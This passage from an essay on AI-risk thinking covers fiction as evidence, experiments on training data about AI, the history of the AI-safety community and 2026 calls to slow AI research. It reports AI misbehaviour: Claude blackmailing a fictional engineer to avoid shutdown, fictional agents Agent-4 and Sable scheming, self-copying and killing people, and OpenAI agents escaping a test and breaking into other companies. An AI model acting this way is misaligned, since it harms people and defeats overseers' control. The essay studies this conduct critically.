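Finally, people overlook other possibilities. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* wonders who would win the war, and forgets to ask whether there would be a war or what other kinds of mind engineers might build. Yudkowsky measures this leap in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. A future as specific as *The Matrix* might need about 100 bits, and people who begin by debating whether it will happen skip the first 98, which are needed to single it out from the alternatives.

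Some of the psychology in Yudkowsky's essay has held up poorly. He wrote that glimpsing a single word can strongly influence people's estimates of probability, and asked how much more damage a two-hour film might do. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce many well-known results of that kind, and when Carpenter and Young reminded Americans of films about killer robots, the reminder had no significant effect on their sample as a whole. But Yudkowsky's logical point, that an invented event is not an observation, holds however little the story sways its audience.

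### The arithmetic of detail

Suppose a story has five details: a company builds a superintelligence, it does so in secret, the machine escapes, it hides on rented computers, and it kills people with an engineered virus. If each detail has a 50 per cent chance and they are independent, the whole story has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3 per cent. Each added detail halves the probability but makes the story easier to picture, and people tend to mistake that ease for likelihood.

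In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because every future that fits the second description also fits the first.

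The details of a well-made story depend on one another. If a story has five details, the first with a 50 per cent chance and each later one with an 80 per cent chance given those before it, the whole story is about 20 per cent likely. The calculation applies only to someone who needs every detail to come true. Ten different stories that exclude one another, each with a 1 in 32 chance, leave a 31 per cent chance that one of them happens. The arithmetic therefore greatly weakens the case for any particular tale of robot conquest, but does much less to weaken a general fear that things will go wrong somehow. The chances of stories in which things go well add up in the same way, so adding them doesn't favour either side.

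### Dismissing a risk because it was in a film

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a risk because it sounds like a film. If screenwriters choose plots without regard to how likely they are, a plot's appearance on screen shouldn't change our estimate of its probability. *Contagion* (2011) is about a virus that passes from bats to people and shuts down much of the world, but nobody could have worked out from the film whether Covid-19 was coming. Green's complaint about *The Terminator* is a guess about where a belief came from, and the belief could still be true.

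This error has confused the debate a good deal. Eden (2016) complained in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, that critics often attack the plots of films instead of researchers' hypotheses, and that some had attributed those plots to writers who had taken care to reject them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of AI, had the same trouble with the press. Its director of futures, Emilia Javorsky, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first raised the subject, every article about its work had a Terminator in it.

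### Malice and indifference

The theory differs from the films most clearly in the machine's goals. Eden found that in nearly all careful accounts of the singularity, the danger is a machine's indifference to people rather than a robot uprising. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, without wishing to enslave them, and they hunted the sea mink to extinction though nobody set out to exterminate it. A superintelligence might destroy a city with as little malice as a road-builder destroying an anthill. Eden still thinks *2001* and *Ex Machina* have subtler machines than *The Terminator*, and that the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who loses control of his own careless magic, is a better guide than Skynet or its robots.

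The endings differ too, because nothing in the argument from superintelligence guarantees the human victory that film audiences expect.

Eden considered malice in machines too implausible to worry about, because hostile emotions would have to appear spontaneously. That was a reasonable view of a machine built from scratch, but companies now train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about hatred and revenge and some of it about murderous computers. A model might pick up malice by imitating that writing. Researchers have begun to test this, and several of the texts they worry about are warnings by people who fear AI.

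### The worried believers' own fiction

Yudkowsky has written a lot of fiction. His best-known work is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel of more than 600,000 words published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. In his version, Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry runs experiments on magic. The novel contains no AI, but it led readers to Yudkowsky's essays because it dramatises the habits of reasoning they teach, and some of those readers went on to his arguments about machines. Near the end, he left Harry surrounded by enemies who would kill him if he raised his wand, and gave readers 60 hours to think of a way out. If they failed, they would get a shorter and sadder ending.

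The novel makes no forecast about AI, so it can hardly mislead readers about that. It could more easily mislead them about its real subject, clear thinking. Harry's methods work because Yudkowsky, who wanted people to learn them, also decided what would work in Harry's world. A reader whom the novel convinces that clear thinking lets an eleven-year-old outwit experienced adults is relying on fictional evidence.

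*AI 2027* is much closer to a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with four colleagues, including Scott Alexander. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is driven mainly to succeed at its tasks and treats its makers' rules as obstacles. It starts to design a successor loyal to itself. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing China, and a few years later the machines kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and a small group of people keeps control.

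A forecast gives a probability to a claim that someone can later check. A scenario follows one path in detail, and its writer may think that path quite unlikely. *AI 2027* had so many details that it was almost certain to be wrong as a whole, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not claim otherwise. They regarded 2027 as roughly the most likely single year for the decisive advances, but did not necessarily think the advances would probably happen by then. Several of them gave later median dates.

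But they also filled the story with dated, measurable claims, and in early 2026 they graded the ones about 2025. They judged that progress on the quantitative measures had run at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that speed, events that take 24 months in the story would take about 37. No film-maker has published such a check, and to that extent *AI 2027* avoids the fallacy. However, the claims they could grade were mostly about things like benchmark scores and money. Moderate accuracy on those is very little evidence about whether a machine like Agent-4 would betray its makers, as the frightening ending requires.

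*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also has a story between its argument and its proposals. A fictional company, Galvanic, sets an AI named Sable to work overnight on hard mathematical problems. Sable hides its plans, copies itself outside the company, gathers money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment, until Sable no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that real events would not go like this. They think the ending is predictable even though the path isn't, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go.

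Sable's story can legitimately be used to refute the claim that a machine without a body could never hurt anybody, since one coherent example is enough for that. It gives no reason to think the catastrophe likely beyond the book's argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose the moves on both sides. The comparison with ice doesn't help, because people have often watched ice cubes melt but have never watched a superintelligence do anything. A reader who finishes the book more frightened by Sable than by the chapters before it has made the mistake that Yudkowsky described in 2007.

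### One scenario that crowded out the rest

A disclaimer may not prevent this. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) describes how, after reading a gripping blog post about superintelligence, he kept thinking about the "god scenario", the sudden arrival of a machine with complete power over humanity. If asked, he would have put its probability well below 50 per cent, but slower or milder futures felt much less real to him. He would watch a funny video of a dog barking at its own reflection and think of how helpless people might one day be.

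Wulfsohn says his liking for science fiction made the scenario easy to relate to. It also made him resist the scenario. He kept telling himself that something so outlandish couldn't be right, and each time was surprised that he couldn't rule it out. He also says that he was excited as well as terrified because he valued intelligence highly, and that his profession had accustomed him to worrying about improbable threats.

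The scenario changed which ideas came to him and what he felt like working on, which is very close to the last step of Yudkowsky's account, but as far as he could tell it did not distort his estimates. He escaped its influence mainly through research that made him think concretely about other futures. Discussions at the research group AI Impacts helped, as did a special report in *The Economist*, though he disagreed with most of its arguments. He admits that he also began to want the other futures to be likelier, because he thought he could be more useful in them. This is one man's memory, and he had no evidence that the same effect had led others in AI safety into bad decisions, though he suspected that many of them had felt it.

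The Future of Life Institute is trying something similar with the public. Scientific American describes its Worldbuilding Competition, in which teams invent futures with friendly AI. In one, a central AI shares out goods fairly, and in another, people belong to digital nations without territory. The institute also helped set up a contest for television scripts. The first winner wrote about a town where AI serves every resident equally until a murder upsets everyone. Javorsky argues that people can't avoid risks or steer towards good futures they haven't imagined.

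These stories are no better as evidence than *The Terminator*, because a contest that asks for hopeful futures will receive them. They make more sense as a remedy for narrow attention. Wulfsohn stopped thinking about one vivid scenario after working through some others, and for that purpose it matters more that the others are different than that they are likely.

### Stories in the training data

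Yudkowsky assumes in his argument that fiction has no effect on what machines later do. That may no longer be true. In March 2025, Turner suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that models trained on many texts about treacherous machines might learn to predict that they will be treacherous themselves. He wanted researchers to avoid "the dark irony of creating evil AI" as a result of some people's worries about it.

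An early experiment gave the idea some support. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained one copy of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first copy cheated more. However, the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that even simple further training on how to behave removed most of the difference. The AI Futures Project had a stake in the matter, since readers had accused it of helping to cause what *AI 2027* describes.

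Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test that began with untrained models. They trained small language models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, on the same general web text and varied only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, including passages about evil machines such as HAL. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful choice. Claude had written the questions from texts on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. For example, it turned Agent-4's plan into a question about whether to build a successor loyal to oneself. The invented documents covered the situations in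 one set of questions, and Tice and colleagues kept the other set out of the documents.

| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, situations in the documents | Harmful choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

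Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones, which added six percentage points on familiar situations and nothing on the others. A model guessing between two choices would be wrong half the time, so the rates of 45 and 51 per cent may reflect confusion as much as a preference for the bad choice. But confusion can't fully explain the rate of 74 per cent on familiar situations when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only at the very end of this training.

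They then gave every model the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made harmful choices 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary one. The model trained on text about bad AI from the start also did better than the ordinary one, at 21 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned what it is. But when the bad examples came late, the model still made harmful choices about 43 per cent of the time.

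Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and the invented documents closely resembled the test. They lacked the resources to repeat the training and see how much the results vary by chance. They removed safety research along with fiction, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of novels and films. When they tried to improve a model with fiction instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the fiction worked much less well than the documents aimed at the test.

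OpenAI tried the method on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, and published mostly negative results that March in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and a second copy on 230,000 of the bad ones, then trained both to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions, the two copies still differed in the expected direction, but by less. In realistic conversations, they did not differ consistently, and both often behaved better than a copy trained on neither set. When the models worked as agents, all three did about equally well on average. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about misalignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, and cautions that it tested only one collection of documents at one stage of training.

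Anthropic drew a more dramatic conclusion in May about tests from the year before, in which Claude had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The company said on X that it believed the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are more careful in their technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*. They think Claude's safety training had not covered work with software tools, so in an unfamiliar, dramatic situation it fell back on what it had learned about AI from the general text it was trained on, "most likely" science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved much more often in a related test when the AI in the scenario had some other name, as if it were playing a different character. Training on documents about Claude's principles,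 together with stories about admirable AI, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

However, correcting the misbehaviour doesn't show what caused it. Kutasov and colleagues almost eliminated it with a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. These conversations were not stories about AI. To test directly whether science fiction was the cause, they would have had to train Claude again without it, which they did not do. A company may also prefer to blame science fiction for its product's behaviour, although Kutasov and colleagues admit to gaps in their own training.

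Together, the experiments show that text about AI can change how a model behaves, especially when the text is plentiful, closely resembles the test and comes late in training. The evidence that existing novels and films have made today's systems dangerous is much weaker. If they had, the worried believers could say this confirms their premise that developers don't really choose a machine's goals, while their critics could say that the believers' own writing had helped give machines bad goals.

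The AI Futures Project thinks that a single scenario is a tiny share of the text AI is trained on, and that companies could filter their data if the effect mattered. It compares relying on the right stories to being locked in a self-driving car that takes its destination from everything people have written, and begging everyone not to mention Death Valley. Turner takes the danger more seriously but agrees about the remedy. In a notice he added to his post, he asked companies to change how they train AI and said he did not want pessimists to stop sharing their opinions.

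## How the community formed, and how outsiders explain it

Most of the people who fear a singularity found one another online, and their first meeting place was run by optimists called Extropians. In 1988 Max More, a philosophy student who had recently moved from Oxford to Los Angeles, helped start the magazine *Extropy*. He meant the word as an opposite of entropy, for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. Extropians expected technology to let people live indefinitely, and some arranged for a company to freeze their bodies until it could.

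In the 1990s More's Extropy Institute ran an email list on which Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all wrote. People who took superhuman machines seriously could argue about them there in detail, which few universities would have encouraged. In 2001 Yudkowsky started his own list, SL4, named after "shock level four", the top of his scale of how strange a future someone can contemplate calmly. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, when its board declared its mission essentially complete.

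### An institute, two blogs and a lot of money

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to build a superintelligence. The institute could take donations and pay Yudkowsky, who was self-taught and had no degree, to think about AI full time. The Singularity Summits, which began at Stanford University in 2006, added publicity and rich contacts. At the 2010 Summit, Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were about to found DeepMind, approached the investor Peter Thiel, a major donor to the institute, and he became one of their first backers. Yudkowsky now wants all work like DeepMind's to stop, but in 2023 Altman credited him with helping DeepMind to get its money and said he had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

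Yudkowsky's blogging probably brought in more people than the Summits did. From late 2006 he and Hanson wrote *Overcoming Bias*, and for about two years Yudkowsky posted almost every day, on probability, evolution and self-deception as well as AI. He thought people rejected his argument about AI because of ordinary mistakes in reasoning, so he set out to teach reasoning first. In 2009 he moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, where any reader could post and vote other posts up or down. LessWrong gave the community its vocabulary and a steady supply of newcomers, many of whom came for advice on thinking clearly or for his Harry Potter novel.

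Bostrom gave the community academic standing. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it sponsored *Overcoming Bias* in its early years. As an Oxford philosopher, he could put the argument to ministers and professors who would not have read it on an internet forum, and *Superintelligence* reached many of them in 2014. Oxford closed the institute in 2024, after a long dispute between Bostrom's group and the Faculty of Philosophy.

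Most of the money came later, from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and income. In 2012 one of its leaders, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend the Singularity Institute. He doubted its competence, and he thought people could build AI as a "tool" that offers advice, like a map program, rather than as an agent that acts. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the importance of the risk. The foundation he then led, Open Philanthropy, gave Yudkowsky's institute $500,000 that year and $3.75 million the next. In 2017, out of the same worry about AI, it also promised $30 million to OpenAI, which was trying to build it, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

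By then the institute had handed the Summit over to Singularity University, a kind of business school that Kurzweil had co-founded, and in January 2013 it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The changes marked a break with the hopeful believers, who kept the word "singularity" and the conferences. MIRI concentrated on the mathematics of how a very capable machine could have reliable goals.

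### The members

In surveys of LessWrong's readers from the early 2010s, about nine in ten were men, computing was the most common occupation, and most had a degree or were studying for one. According to *2022 Survey Results*, respondents' mean age was 27 in every survey from 2009 to 2014 and 28 in 2016. By 2023 it had reached 30.5. If the readers of 2009 had all stayed and nobody had joined, it would have been about 41, so most of the 2023 respondents must have arrived later. People find the community when young, and many of them leave.

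These surveys include only people who chose to answer, and fewer than 200 did in 2022. LessWrong readers don't necessarily fear AI. When the organisers asked in 2011 which disaster readers feared most, about 18 per cent chose an engineered pandemic, about 17 per cent chose unfriendly AI, and slightly fewer chose nuclear war.

The journalist Andrew Marantz visited some of the worried believers in Berkeley for the *New Yorker* in 2024. His article, *OK DOOMER*, opens in the apartment of Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, who describes her job as "thinking about whether A.I. will destroy the world". She had air purifiers, a well-stocked pantry and a machine for laboratory-quality RNA tests, and Marantz couldn't decide whether these belonged to a future of ease or of constant vigilance. At one gathering, Grace and a neuroscientist who hopes to emulate a human brain discussed whether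 written English needs more punctuation marks, while two computer scientists nearby argued about how to tell whether an AI model is hiding what it can do. The article shows how far work and friendship overlap among the people at the centre, though reporters look for vivid households and most people who worry about AI surely live in more ordinary ones.

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied the same world more systematically in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They treat it as an epistemic community, meaning a network of people who share a body of claimed knowledge and moral commitments, and who influence policy through them. They describe four ways its members spread their ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and contests with cash prizes. A student might read a forum, get advice from a charity on which career would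 do the most good, win an essay prize and then take a job in a laboratory or a government office without meeting anyone who disputes the basic premises.

Close networks and shared jargon help such a group work quickly, but they may also lead to a monoculture. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes this warning from Ahmed's work, as well as the point that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. They had little choice in the 2000s, when hardly any academic journal would have taken the subject seriously, but that excuse is much weaker now.

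### Timelines, probabilities and bets

Members of this community ask one another for their "timelines", meaning how soon they expect machines to match or surpass people, much as others ask what someone does for a living. They learned from Yudkowsky's essays to state beliefs as probabilities, and they say they have "updated" when they change a probability in response to new evidence. Unlike "probably", which is compatible with any outcome, a number can be checked over many predictions, because about eighty of every hundred made at 80 per cent should come true.

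They have also bet on their forecasts, as Yudkowsky did in 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100 up front, because nobody could collect if the world ended, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 if it doesn't, so he would break even on average if the probability were one half.

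Kokotajlo gave a more typical example in July 2026, when he revised his probabilities for several possible futures within about a day of some unexpectedly good news. He called them "just my guesses", admitted that they didn't add up to 100 because he had left out some outcomes, and said he still thought it valuable to write numbers down and keep them consistent. Such openness makes a person easier to correct. But nobody can check a forecast of extinction against many similar cases, and putting a number on a guess can make it look more solid than it is, particularly when the people comparing numbers have all read the same essays.

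### Whether to build carefully or stop

The worried believers disagree most about whether anyone who shares their fear should be building AI. DeepMind's founders knew the argument for fearing AI before they started the company. Musk and Altman launched OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google, which had bought DeepMind, with the technology. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they wanted to be more careful than OpenAI. MIRI, by contrast, used to put research first but made public persuasion its priority in 2024, because it no longer expected research to succeed in time without an international halt.

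Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the case for building AI. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, and rejects the idea that it is fixed. In what he calls a "race to the top", a careful company can publish its safety methods, attract staff who care about them and so push its rivals to copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

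Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent without a careful AI company. Suppose also that if one enters, the extra competition raises the risk from its rivals' systems to 25 per cent, while the risk from its own is only 10 per cent. If the company has a chance *s* of being first to build a superintelligence, the total risk is 10*s* + 25(1 − *s*) per cent, which is below 20 only if *s* is more than a third. If its example instead makes the rivals safer, as Amodei believes, it helps whatever its chance of being first. If even its own system would be lethal, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it can only do harm. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, though people on both sides have based their careers on guesses about them.

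The open letters of recent years show the same division. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, some leading researchers signed a 2023 call for a six-month pause, but Musk was the only company head who did. The heads of the main laboratories readily signed the extinction statement of the same year, which asked for no restrictions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it. People from far outside the community signed that statement, including the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

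### A secular apocalypse

Outsiders have often attributed the worried believers' fear to causes other than their arguments. Such an explanation doesn't show that the fear is unfounded, just as a mushroom may be poisonous even if someone avoids it because of his grandmother's ghost stories.

The source of a belief matters when others take the believer's word for it. Suppose an expert would warn of a danger 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. The warning should then triple a listener's odds that the danger is real. If the expert would warn 90 per cent of the time either way, the warning should leave the odds unchanged. In an abstract for a talk at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), Ahmed calls understanding the community's culture "crucial" to evaluating its claims. She is right about claims that people accept on trust, such as a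 stated probability of doom, but people can judge an argument they can follow step by step without knowing who made it.

The oldest of these explanations is religious. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued that writers such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had applied the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses to technology. They thought the present world was badly flawed, expected a new one soon, and hoped to enter it in perfected bodies. The parallel is close, but Geraci drew it mostly from people who looked forward to the singularity. It fits Yudkowsky's views in 1998 better than his current ones, because he now expects everyone to die together, with no salvation for believers.

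The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied the fearful side more closely, and finds both hope and despair in the same circles. One of her examples is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted on LessWrong in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years. Singler reasonably compares it with Pascal's wager, in which a person believes in God as a precaution. But most worried believers thought the basilisk was silly, and it is not among the five premises of their usual argument.

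Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) treats fear of AI as the latest in a century of widespread fears that technology would destroy civilisation. Earlier ones involved nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and a hotter planet, and civilisation has survived. The essay finds nothing similar in the early Industrial Revolution. Victorian intellectuals worried about running out of coal, but the public took no notice. The first popular fear of this sort came just after the First World War, when almost every pundit in the West suddenly expected new weapons to end civilisation. Medieval Christians awaiting the Last Judgment differed in expecting a permanent utopia, brought about by Christ rather than technology.

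This record should make people suspicious of the next popular prediction of doom, but it is weak evidence about AI in particular, and the essay itself separates the general pattern from the plausibility of each prediction. A correct prediction of extinction would leave nobody to record it, so the list could only ever contain failures. The list is also short. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened in *n* trials, gives 1/(*n* + 2), or one in seven after five failed predictions. The rule favors predictions of doom because it starts by assuming that every rate of success is equally likely, but five failures alone can't support an estimate near zero.

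The pundits of the 1920s were also partly right. Some foresaw the bombing of cities, though they exaggerated what it would achieve, and the alarm helped produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting the great powers' navies.

### The corporation as the model for the machine

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang proposed another source for the fear in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Musk had imagined an AI that was told to pick strawberries and covered the world with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies already behave like this, because they pursue growth single-mindedly, treat damage to everyone else as irrelevant, and lack insight, by which he meant the ability to stop and ask whether a goal is worth having. He thought that when entrepreneurs try to imagine a superintelligence, they imagine their own kind of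 capitalism and are frightened by it.

This is a shrewd account of some company heads, but Turing, Good and Vinge had no companies to project onto machines, and Bostrom was a young philosopher when he published the paperclip example in 2003. A worried believer can also use the comparison. A corporation consists of human beings who can refuse orders and whom a court can punish. If people still can't make it pursue good ends, they have little reason to expect better control over a machine without those checks. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that both fears can apply to the same event. OpenAI trained its agents to be persistent and resourceful, as a company might want its salesmen to be, and they harmed other people in pursuing the task.

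### Eugenics and ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to these circles, gave the most hostile explanation in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funding and a dream of superior beings spreading through space, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They say the dream leads companies to build vaguely defined systems that nobody can properly test, while talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI already harms.

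The institutions' history supports the claim about shared members and money, since the same few people appear on the Extropian list, on LessWrong, at Oxford and among the laboratories' early funders. Some ugly evidence also supports the claim about ancestry. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to the Extropian list in which he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur.

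The best reply is that this lineage has little bearing on the argument for fear. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also gave statisticians the idea of correlation, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason. Most modern transhumanists say they want people to be free to choose enhancement, whereas the eugenicists sterilised people by force. The bundle also explains a wish to build superintelligence much better than a wish to forbid it, and it puts Kurzweil and Yudkowsky under one label although they draw opposite conclusions. Gebru and Torres's practical recommendation, that engineers should build systems for a defined purpose so they can test them, does not depend on the genealogy, and Yudkowsky would probably welcome it.

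### Commercial interest

Many people suspect that companies warn of catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful, or because strict rules would burden smaller competitors more. Events in 2026 gave them good reason to. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed confidential draft papers for a share offering when Amodei called for slower progress, and that Musk, who backed him, runs a company that had raised $20 billion to develop AI faster. The Chinese newspaper Global Times instead saw Amodei's proposal as serving a national interest, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI.

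Self-interest explains the executives' choice of words better than it explains the fear itself, which is decades older than the industry. It also predicts that people will stop warning when warnings harm their interests. But the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 to protest at the risks AI companies were taking, which is unlikely to help sell AI. The companies' record is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, and that both were said to be working on more powerful ones. Independent safety researchers also have an interest, because their grants depend on donors who think the danger is serious, though most of these researchers could earn more at an AI laboratory.

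### Fear inside the laboratories

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that there was "a real risk" of progress moving faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, but they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing such work.

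Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down together, but one that slows down alone loses ground and still faces the danger from the others. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

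The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list of people who had signed the open letter by frontier lab employees on its first day. It had 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous, and later passed 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. By these figures, 96 per cent of the staff at these companies did not sign, though many more may agree with the letter, since signing a public letter about one's employer takes courage.

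Six weeks later Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, "drastically" so since the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

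He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive or scheme in any interesting way. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

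Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, that laboratories in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis and Musk also expressed support, while Donald Trump refused on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". In November Amodei also proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, but he still described a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

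That puts him near the worried believers, but he is not quite one of them. He expects the same feedback loop and now spends much of his time on its dangers. But he believes the right choices can make the risk very small, and in January he dismissed the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 as often "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Some of the employees come from the older community. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic used to work at MIRI, and Victoria Krakovna of Google co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Others share the community's forecast, but the list shows no such history for them. Michael Tontchev, an engineer at Meta, expects superhuman AI within three to ten years and compares resisting a rogue one to playing chess against it: "You will just lose." David Clyde of OpenAI fears every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown.

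Many of their fellow signatories would not describe themselves this way. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks the likeliest outcomes are good. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, a hopeful but cautious believer, looks forward to a "pantheon" of superintelligences and promises to fight any permanent pause. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic lists jobs, democracy and the environment among her worries. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing might do more harm than good but would rather plan it than improvise it in a crisis. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded that the signatories don't agree with one another. Only 70 people left comments on the first day, so nobody can tell how many of the rest are worried believers. They all made the same request to government, but people can do that without sharing a forecast, a vocabulary or a habit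 of quoting probabilities.

The drafters seem to have wanted the statement to be ambiguous. Soares objected, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, that it was "softpedaling". He suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean agents that hack companies, while signatories could privately take it to mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately as ambiguous as possible, but he approved because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatories.

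## What a p(doom) number refers to

A p(doom) stated without an outcome or a time period is as ambiguous as a phrase like "emerging risks", though it looks more precise. Someone whose p(doom) is 20 per cent may mean a one-in-five chance that AI will kill everyone, or that it will leave people alive but no longer in charge, and may be thinking of this decade or of all future time.

### From a blog comment to the headlines

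The expression probably first appeared in May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a LessWrong comment. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, it began as an inside joke. It spread beyond the community in 2023, when Hinton and other well-known researchers began warning the public, and in 2024 an Australian rock band named its record label p(doom) Records. By June 2025 the trade press was explaining the term to office workers, in articles such as eWeek's *AI p(doom) Debate*. In September 2026 millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the result as an online panic.

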